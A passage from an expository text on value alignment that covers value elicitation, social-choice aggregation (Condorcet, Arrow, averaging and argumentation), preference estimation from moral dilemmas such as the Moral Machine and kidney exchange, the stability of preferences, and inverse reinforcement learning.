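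People asked about their values name general ones as well as ones specific to the context. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants discussing the use of language models in research named scientific integrity and research reliability, but also sustainability, respect and human care. A designer who kept only the research-specific values would discard others that the participants wanted to uphold everywhere.

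### The Axies method

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) developed *Axies*, a method for finding the values relevant to one context. Software selects from what the public has written about a topic, and a small group of annotators reads the selections and works out the values behind them.

1. The researchers collect opinions. They used two consultations from spring 2020, in which Dutch residents chose between policies and could explain their choices. One produced 59,461 usable opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions, and the other 3,221 on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân.
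2. Each annotator explores the opinions alone. A language model turns every opinion into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The software then picks the opinion furthest in meaning from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already noted. She reads it and can add a value with some keywords. For instance, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" might lead her to add mental health. She stops when several new opinions in a row change nothing.
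3. The group consolidates its lists. The software presents pairs of values, starting with the most similar, and the annotators merge them, reword them or leave them as they are.
4. The annotators write a defining goal for each value. For economic prosperity, it was "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

Six annotators worked in two groups of three, and each group covered both topics. Exploration took each person a little over an hour per topic, and consolidation took each group just under two hours. The groups listed 11 and 9 values for Covid-19, and 14 and 13 for energy.

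Two policy experts and 52 online workers then assessed the lists. The 2022 study added Schwartz's ten values and 20 more workers. The experts judged that the values found for a topic would help a policymaker on that topic more than Schwartz's would. The workers labelled 100 opinions on each topic with the values behind them. They found the Axies values in the opinions more often than Schwartz's, and agreed more about which applied. Agreement was low for every list, though, and with Schwartz's values it was poor on average. The workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid-19 ones. Liscio and colleagues attribute this clarity to years of refinement.

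These results are fair evidence that a list made for a topic is better for sorting opinions about it, but weaker evidence that different annotators would find the same values. Liscio and colleagues call the two lists for each topic consistent because every value on one list overlapped with some value on the other, but they counted two values as overlapping if workers had labelled even one opinion with both. The annotators also had a lot in common. All six were researchers working on values, and they and the two experts were highly educated, aged between 20 and 35 and living in the Netherlands. The residents who wrote the opinions did not help draw up the lists, a weakness that the 2023 paper acknowledges.

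The choice of categories can affect a decision even when two lists cover the same concerns. One energy group listed fairness as a single value, while the other covered it with two, equal opportunities and regional benefits. Suppose a resident has no strong views and spreads 100 points evenly over whichever list she receives. Fairness gets about 8 points (100 ÷ 13) from the first list, while its two counterparts together get about 14 (200 ÷ 14) from the second. The annotators' decision to split the value nearly doubles its weight, although her opinion is the same.

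### Turning values into requirements

A machine cannot follow a list of values until someone works out what each one requires of it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) does this for a body sensor network, a medical system that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The method consists of elicitation, modelling, analysis and negotiation.

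For this system, elicitation identified privacy and autonomy as the main ethical principles. Autonomy is too vague to check, so the method uses the patient's consent as a proxy. Consent becomes a goal: to monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. The engineers break this goal down into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of monitoring, obtaining consent and switching to partial monitoring. Software translates the tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless …", and another program searches for situations in which the system cannot obey all the rules.

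Meaning can get lost at any of these steps. The formal version of the consent goal is

for every sensor *s*: if consent is full and *s* is not authorised, do not monitor *s*.

The "if" part is false for a patient who has agreed only to partial monitoring, so the formula alone forbids nothing in her case. But she is the patient most likely to have unauthorised sensors, so another rule has to protect her.

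The automatic check found a serious conflict. Suppose a patient is outdoors, the system is tracking her vital signs, and she reduces her consent to partial monitoring. One rule then requires the system to stop outdoor tracking, and another requires it to continue any tracking it has started. The designers had good reasons for both rules, and could easily have missed the conflict until a real patient reduced her consent in this way.

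Two experts in requirements engineering and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. This protects the patient's privacy but does much less for her autonomy, because she withdrew her consent to the tracking and the sensors are still running. No patient took part in the meeting, although the people who would wear the sensors should judge whether the solution was a good one. Silva Junior and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it shows that the method can reveal a conflict of values before a system is released.

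The method also separates "hard" ethics, such as safety, which are non-negotiable, from "soft" ethics, such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which allow trade-offs. This classification is itself a moral position, because a philosopher who thinks that a competent adult's refusal forbids further pressure would class autonomy as hard.

### When majorities go in circles

Suppose Annie, her daughter and her doctor all have standing, and they agree that the robot has three options when Annie misses a dose: leave her alone, remind her again or tell the nurse. The doctor thinks repeated reminders annoy patients and achieve nothing.

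| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie | leave alone | remind | tell nurse |
| Daughter | remind | tell nurse | leave alone |
| Doctor | tell nurse | leave alone | remind |

Annie and the doctor prefer leaving her alone to reminding her. Annie and her daughter prefer a reminder to telling the nurse. But the daughter and the doctor prefer telling the nurse to leaving Annie alone. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

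A designer could get a decision by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between leaving Annie alone and reminding her, leaving her alone wins and then loses to telling the nurse. The option that sits out the first vote always wins in this example, so whoever sets the order of voting makes the decision.

Other voting rules have other problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more voters, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

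- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. A designer might instead give each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. This never produces a cycle, but it fails the third condition. In Annie's case, all three options tie on 3 points. Suppose the nurse goes on holiday and the robot can no longer tell her. Leaving Annie alone then beats reminding her by 2 points to 1, although nobody has changed how they rank those two options.

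Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options will give up at least one attractive condition, so somebody has to judge which condition matters least. It does not imply that groups can never decide fairly or that all rules are equally bad. The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. Cycles also cannot arise when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, as might happen if the three were voting on how many reminders Annie should get. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it leaves open what a group could do with information about how strongly people feel.

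### Averaging strengths and weights

Baum discusses strength of preference as a way out of Condorcet's paradox. Suppose that the three people score each option from 0 to 10.

| Person | Leave alone | Remind | Tell nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Doctor | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Leaving Annie alone now wins. But averaging treats Annie's 10 and the doctor's 10 as equally strong feelings, and nobody can check whether they are. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the doctor expects this result and reports 6 instead of 8 for leaving Annie alone, that option's average falls to 5.3 and the robot tells the nurse, as the doctor wanted.

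Some people will not accept any score as a fair statement of their view. In Baum's example, one person thinks excessive pollution should be absolutely forbidden, and another thinks the same about restrictions on how people drive. A machine cannot average these views if it records both as infinitely strong. Capping each at a score of 10 makes averaging possible but misrepresents what both people believe.

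Different ways of averaging favour different people. Suppose five residents of a care home rate how much their shared robot should value privacy, giving 2, 2, 2, 3 and 8. Liscio and colleagues describe two principles for finding a consensus. The utilitarian principle stays as close as possible to the majority, which here means choosing the number with the smallest total distance from the five answers. The egalitarian principle makes the largest distance from any resident's answer as small as possible. The last column of the table shows the results if the fifth resident exaggerates and answers 10.

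| Rule | Honest answers | Fifth resident says 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (smallest total distance) | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary average | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Egalitarian (smallest maximum distance) | 5 | 6 |

The utilitarian rule ignores the fifth resident, and the egalitarian rule gives her as much influence as the other four together. Protecting a minority this way also makes the result easier to manipulate, and Liscio and colleagues warn that one false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. They report that Lera-Leri and colleagues devised a method that computes a consensus under either principle or others, and tested it on answers to a survey of values across Europe. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* similarly treats combining several value systems as an optimisation problem. An optimiser can find the best compromise once someone has defined "best", but choosing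 between 2 and 5 for the care home is a moral decision about how much a minority should count.

Sometimes a compromise represents nobody. If half the care home's residents want privacy to count for 0 and half want it to count for 10, a robot set to 5 will suit none of them. Liscio and colleagues recommend looking for several consensuses when people fall into distinct groups. The care home could then give its robots different settings on different floors, but a country choosing one set of pandemic rules cannot do that as easily.

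In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines the different considerations that bear on a decision. They observe that machine ethics typically uses moral aggregation, while value alignment tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly. A designer can easily confuse the two, because a weighted sum can do both. If Annie's robot gives privacy a weight of 3, the number might mean that privacy matters less than health, or it might mean that only three residents in ten care about privacy, which would not show that it matters less.

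### Stakeholders who argue

Scores and votes don't capture why people want what they want. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes an architecture that combines people's reasons. Each stakeholder in the machine's decisions has a software agent to represent them. If all the stakeholders agree that an available action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, the agents put forward arguments, and the machine works out which ones can be accepted together.

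In one example, a smart home with air sensors detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

| Argument | Put forward by | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert us, and then do not alert the police. | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | the law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so alert the police. | health, legality |
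| C | manufacturer | We should do good to our customers, so do not report them unless the law requires it. | good to consumers, privacy |
| D | teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. | none |
| E | the home's own knowledge | The smoking is recreational. | none |

A and C each conflict with B. D attacks B on the separate ground that smoking is not always illegal, but E defeats D. This leaves two sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every outside attack. One set is B and E, and the other is A, C and E.

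To choose between them, the home ranks the values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. It then applies what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle: one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The set with B contains legality, which outranks every value in the other set, so the home alerts the police.

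With a ranking like this one, only the highest value in each set matters. Legality outranks all five values that the parents and the manufacturer appeal to. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would not involve the police. Under the elitist principle, which Liao and colleagues also consider, the two sets are equally good and the home has no basis for choosing. The designers' choice of ranking and principle therefore determines what the home does.

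A good argument can still settle the decision even if only one person makes it. Suppose the home learned that the teenager was smoking for a medical reason. E would disappear, D would defeat B, and the home would not alert the police under any ranking of the values. In a vote, the teenager would have been outnumbered, however good the argument. The home can also explain its decision by listing the arguments it accepted and what defeated the rest.

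Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply such rankings eventually, and suggest that users could choose their own for less critical systems, such as a smart home. In this family, that would probably let the parents decide how much the law counts against their own autonomy. Liao and colleagues also leave open how to treat the stakeholders fairly. For example, a user who sees everyone else's norms before writing her own can write them so that they prevail.

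| Method | What people supply | Where it works well | What designers still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | rankings | two options, or options on one scale | the options and the voting rule |
| Averaging | scores or weights | matters of degree | the scale and whose distance counts |
| Argued agreement | norms and reasons | disputes that depend on facts | the ranking of values and how to compare sets |

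Designers can combine these methods. The people in Annie's case could argue first, to expose factual mistakes, and then vote on any remaining disagreements. Other researchers hold votes among statistical models of people's choices, or ask the public which principles a language model should follow. They face the same decisions about participants, categories and rules.

### Contesting the procedure

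A defender of participation can accept that all these decisions are value judgements but reply that people can at least see and challenge them. Annie can object to a published list of values that leaves out privacy, or to a rule that lets her doctor and daughter outvote her, whereas she cannot object to a number hidden in a program. Courts and parliaments also depend on contestable rules, and people can change those rules through the same institutions.

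Liscio and colleagues illustrate how such challenges might work with an imaginary citizen, Amber, who takes part in a consultation on Covid-19 rules. The system estimates that her values differ noticeably from the group's, and her software agent finds three possible explanations. The list may lack a value she holds (a problem of identification), the system may have misread what she did (estimation), or she may dispute that she differs from the group at all (aggregation). Amber and other participants can then ask for a new value on the list, better software for a minority language, or an egalitarian rule in place of a utilitarian one. Liscio and colleagues also want people to consent to the process and to have explicit channels for dissent.

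This is a good reply to anyone who thinks designers may as well choose the values themselves. Amber can show that a particular stage has gone wrong, and others can check whether she is right. But a channel for objections gives the most influence to those who use it most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it, began producing obscenities because a vocal minority kept teaching it to. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also manipulate a society's values to bias the machines that follow them.

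Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose to bring a system's norms and its members' values into line by refining the norms and influencing the values. A care home could then remove a conflict over privacy by persuading its residents to stop minding about it, but Annie would have little reason to welcome that. People therefore also need to be able to contest attempts to influence their values.

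Openness helps least those who have no standing. The patients who might have objected to the sensor network's new rules were not at the meeting, and cattle and future generations cannot complain. All of them depend on someone inside the procedure to object on their behalf. Baum points out that women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

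## Estimating moral preferences from choices between cases

Most people find it easier to judge a particular case than to say how much privacy matters compared with health. Researchers can therefore show people pairs of cases, ask them to choose one from each pair, and estimate from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Much of this research has studied which of two patients should get a kidney and whom a self-driving car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone.

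### From choices to weights

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers choose the features that describe each case, such as how many years of life a patient would gain from a transplant.
2. They show a respondent pairs of cases that differ in these features.
3. They record which case she chooses in each pair.
4. They calculate the weights on the features that best fit her choices.

The usual tool for the last step is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), it is the most widely used choice model that allows for errors in people's answers. It gives each case a utility *u*, which is the weighted sum of the case's features. The probability that the respondent chooses A over B is then

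P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If the utilities are equal, the probability is ½. It approaches 1 as A's lead over B grows.

Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each child who depends on the patient, and −0.2 for each alcoholic drink the patient had per day before the diagnosis.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
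| Years of life gained | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | +1.0 |
| Child dependents | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Drinks per day | −0.2 | 0 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 |

The probability that she chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%.

In practice, the researchers know her choices and have to find the weights. A computer tries a set of weights and calculates the probability they give to each of her answers. The weights in the table give a probability of 0.69 to the answer "A" and 0.31 to "B". The computer multiplies the probabilities of all the answers she gave and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible.

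The fitted weights also predict her choice between patients she has never seen. Suppose C would gain 15 years, has one child and had two drinks a day, while D would gain 25 years, has no children and did not drink. Then u(C) = 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.6 and u(D) = 2.5, so her predicted probability of choosing C is 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), or 29%.

The ratios between the weights show her trade-offs. A child counts as much as five years of life, because 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently she answers. If all three weights were twice as large, her trade-offs would be the same, but she would choose A over B 83% of the time. A large weight can therefore mean that a feature matters a lot to her or that she answers consistently.

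### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website built at the MIT Media Lab. Each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. The victims can be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Some dilemmas involve a single contrast, such as old against young, and others mix the characters at random.

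*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included many Latin American countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Participants volunteered and were mostly young, male and college-educated, so these figures are a poor guide to what a whole country thinks.

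Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to each country's answers and treats the resulting 137 sets of weights as voters, which gives small countries as much influence as large ones. The analysis excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model fits under 50% of the answers. The second threshold is lenient, since random guessing would match about half of the answers.

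### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine data to build a system that could make these choices for a car. They intended it as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people and fitted a separate set of 23 weights for each person. Their model is closely related to Bradley-Terry, but assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

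A car with a split second to react cannot run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged their weights into a single model. They proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters for this averaged model. Any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, will accept the option with the highest average utility. Because the averaged model places every option on one scale, voting cycles cannot arise.

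However, the averaging step can overrule a majority. Suppose three people compare swerving with going straight. Swerving has a lead of 1 for two of them and −4 for the third. The average lead is (1 + 1 − 4) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.67, so the car goes straight although two of the three would prefer it to swerve.

In the Moral Machine data, the averaged model seems to disagree only rarely with a vote among the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the two on 3,000 test dilemmas and found that they agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But they could only compare models with other models, not with the choices the 1.3 million people would have made, because those choices are unknown.

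The individual models are also based on very little evidence, because people answered an average of about 14 questions each, fewer than the number of weights. In a simulation with 20 voters and 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true weights only 74.6% of the time. More voters help, because random errors partly cancel out. With ten features, doubling the number of simulated voters from 20 to 40 raised the accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%.

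*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents another way to estimate a person's weights from a few answers. The model assumes that the weights of people in a group come from a common distribution, so the group's answers help estimate each member's weights. This improves predictions on the Moral Machine data, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual person towards her group until she has given enough answers to show that she differs from it.

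Asking more questions avoids that problem. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in which many of a Pittsburgh food charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered up to 100 questions about who should receive donated food. The models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Kidney exchanges use a similar method for a decision that algorithms already make. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is incompatible. An exchange arranges swaps so that each patient receives a compatible kidney from another patient's donor. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and they save different people.

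In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 people to name patient features that an allocation policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the researchers had given it as an example in the question. Health problems linked to behaviour came next (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9).

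They then turned these into three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other major health problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
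| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Each score is exp(*u*), where *u* is the utility in the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance of choosing one patient over another is therefore her score divided by the sum of the two scores. For the top two patients, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236), or 81%.

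Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such scores as measures of social benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score will be nine times as high, but saving her is not necessarily nine times as valuable. Almost everyone may agree on a choice while thinking it makes only a slight difference.

Freedman and colleagues limited this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. A patient's high score therefore never reduces the number of transplants. They also replaced the scores with eight evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, which kept the ranking but removed the large gaps. In their simulations, this change made very little difference to who got a kidney.

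The ranking itself greatly changed which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type, whereas the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. The total number of matches stayed about the same. Nearly all of the effect fell on patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, such as patients with blood type O. The policy would hardly affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but one with type O might lose her chance of a transplant.

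Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these particular scores in a real exchange. They say that doctors, patients, donors and policymakers would need to take part, and that features such as age would need more than two possible values.

### When people change their answers

A survey that asks each question once cannot show whether a respondent would give the same answer a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices between kidney patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make these pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

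In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three easy pairs, but 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for one pair of patients. Their answers were also less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar utilities. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, because similar utilities put the probability of choosing either patient near ½. The model treats such changes as random error, but a person may be indifferent between the patients, unsure what she thinks, or changing her mind.

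Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. On average, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people did so for 73.4%. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models for different sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within a person could therefore come from the fitting rather than from changes in the person's judgments.

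Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and changed them more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that some people's views drifted. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. The 404 were among 1,410 people who took part, and those who dropped out may have answered less carefully or less consistently.

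The form of the question can also affect the answer. Studies of economic preferences have found that people make different trade-offs when they choose between two options than when they fill in a missing number to make the options equally good. A respondent might choose a parent of two over a patient who would gain ten more years, and then contradict that choice by saying that two children are worth only eight years. Both answers are evidence about her trade-off.

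Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many people. That is plausible for random slips, but not for an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction, such as the wording of a question. Averaging also doesn't help someone who wants a machine to reflect her own views. If Annie's care robot learned her views from her answers on one bad morning, averaging over a million other patients would not correct its estimate of what she values.

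### What people say about their choices

Even perfectly stable answers may come from reasoning that a weighted sum cannot represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which patients they would choose to receive a kidney and why. Many felt that weighting features came closest to how they decided, and some added up points for each patient. But participants could only say which features mattered more, not by how much, and their explanations often departed from a simple sum.

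Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear versions of a feature. One said that she did not distinguish between one child and two, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering in either case. A weighted sum cannot express this, because it adds as much for the second child as for the first. The designer can replace the number of children with a yes-or-no feature for having children, but that would misrepresent people who do count them.

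Other participants made the importance of one feature depend on another. Two thought dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Several ignored small differences, and some ranked the features. One looked first at years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close.

A rule like that can even lead to choices that no utilities could reproduce. For example, someone might choose the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the difference is less than five years, in which case she chooses the one with more dependents.

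| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

She chooses B over A and C over B, because each gap is only four years. But she chooses A over C, because that gap is eight years. No set of utilities can match all three choices, because B would have to be higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

A defender of the weighted sum could say that she has made a mistake and that the model improves on her rule by removing the contradiction. She might well agree if someone showed her the three choices together. But the model resolves the contradiction without her input, and she might have preferred to resolve it differently.

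### The same choices for different reasons

A model can predict someone's choices well without capturing her reasons. Some of the people Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed counted heavy drinking against a patient because they took it as a sign that she would not look after the new kidney. Others held her responsible for damaging the old one. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker in most pairs, so the model could give both the same weight, such as −0.2 per drink.

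People who count heavy drinking against a patient who needs a kidney may disagree once she has completed treatment and stayed sober for years. Those who worried about the new kidney would no longer count her drinking against her, but those who blamed her for it still might. If the survey records only how much she drank before the diagnosis, the model will subtract the same amount in either case. More answers to the same questions would make the weight more precise without showing which reason people had.

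This problem arises partly because the designer fixes the features in advance. The Moral Machine records each victim's gender and profession, which many people think should not affect who lives. It leaves out the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to account for. Leaving a feature out is also a moral decision, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out about the Moral Machine's omission of race and ethnicity. The paper argues that the result is then neither an accurate record of a culture's values nor a set of values with an ethical basis.

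Leaving out race can still be right, since a designer may have good moral reasons to keep racial prejudice out of a machine. But she then relies on her own judgement rather than the respondents'. Freedman and colleagues relied less on their own judgement by asking the public which features to include, although they still chose the wording, the cut-off and the two values of each feature. They also warn that omitting race may not prevent subtler forms of bias.

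Respondents may also fill in missing features themselves. Some interviewees wanted more information about the patients and said it could change their decision. A respondent who imagines a patient's children as toddlers on Monday and as adults on Friday may change her answer without changing her values.

### Better questions and richer models

Repeating questions is the simplest remedy for unstable answers. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, independently each time she is asked. If researchers ask three times and take the majority, the probability of getting her usual answer is 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high, and think a single session may be enough when people have clear preferences. But if someone has changed her mind for a good reason, the majority may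 be answers she no longer accepts.

Researchers can also learn more from each answer by choosing the next question based on earlier answers. Suppose they want to know how many years of life a respondent thinks one dependent is worth. They first ask her to choose between a patient who would gain ten extra years and one who has a dependent. If she chooses the first patient, she values a dependent at less than ten years, so they next try five. They continue this way, halving the remaining range with each answer.

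One wrong answer can ruin this procedure's estimate. If a dependent is worth eight years to her but she answers the first question wrongly, the researchers will conclude that the value is above ten and never test lower values. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an adaptive method of this general kind and assumes that the person has one true utility function and makes no errors. That is risky for moral questions, because the most informative questions are those where the options seem almost equally good to the person, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least stable there. A safer procedure would lower the probability of the values that an answer counts against, without ruling them out, and return to important questions later.

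Richer models can represent some of the thinking that a weighted sum leaves out. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses the data from Boerstler and colleagues and also simulates people who follow known rules. One simulated person values years of life by their logarithm, so that going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Another chooses the patient favoured by more features. These simulations let researchers check whether a method recovers the right rule, which they cannot do with real people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a person's explicit rules for the cases they cover and a weighted sum for the rest.

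A flexible model needs more answers, however, and may treat random slips as principles. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) tries to prevent this with a language model that reads people's explanations as well as their choices. The language model also receives a weighted sum fitted to the person's earlier answers and is instructed to follow it unless there is a specific reason not to. It may override the sum if, for example, the person has explained that she will not trade one consideration against another. This method uses evidence that an ordinary survey discards, but the language model has to infer whether an odd answer reflects a principle or a slip, which the person could often settle if asked.

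Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions as they talked. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents mattered. A survey that recorded only their first answers would have missed these changes. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues therefore suggest adding short discussions to surveys, since interviewing everyone would cost too much. They also suggest using citizens' assemblies for decisions that affect a whole society.

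Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a more systematic process based on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In their example, an algorithm gives kidneys first to patients in better general health. This seems reasonable until people test it and find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. They can then revise the principle and test it again. The respondent with the five-year rule could do the same if the researchers showed her that she had chosen B over A, C over B and A over C. She might decide that four years of life matter after all, or that she cares more about dependents than she had realised. The researchers would learn more from either answer than from another sixty pairs.

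## Inferring values from observed behaviour

A nurse who has visited patients for twenty years may not be able to say how much weight she gives a patient's refusal against a missed dose, but she makes that judgement several times a day. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the weights behind such decisions by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy.

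Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as doses taken and reminders given, and search for the weights:

1. Count how often each feature occurs in the observed behaviour.
2. Guess a set of weights and work out the best policy for them.
3. Count how often each feature occurs under that policy.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the two sets of counts match.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

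Suppose the nurse keeps reminding Annie until she takes her pill, which requires two reminders on average. At least three reward functions would make this policy optimal.

| Reward function | Dose taken | Dose missed | Each reminder | Total for reminding | Total for leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health matters and reminders intrude | 4 | −4 | −1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | −4 |
| Reminders are good in themselves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
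| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits because every policy is optimal when every reward is zero, so it would fit equally well if the nurse threw the pills away.

The differences matter when the situation changes. Suppose a pharmacy offers a skin patch that delivers the medicine without reminders. A robot with the first reward function would use the patch, because 4 is more than 2. A robot with the second would refuse it and keep reminding her, and a robot with the third would have no reason to do either.

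Researchers deal with this by adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Some early algorithms pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Watching the nurse in more situations also helps, because if she switches to the patch, the second reward function no longer fits. Some ambiguity always remains, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that kind is harmless.

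### When people may be irrational

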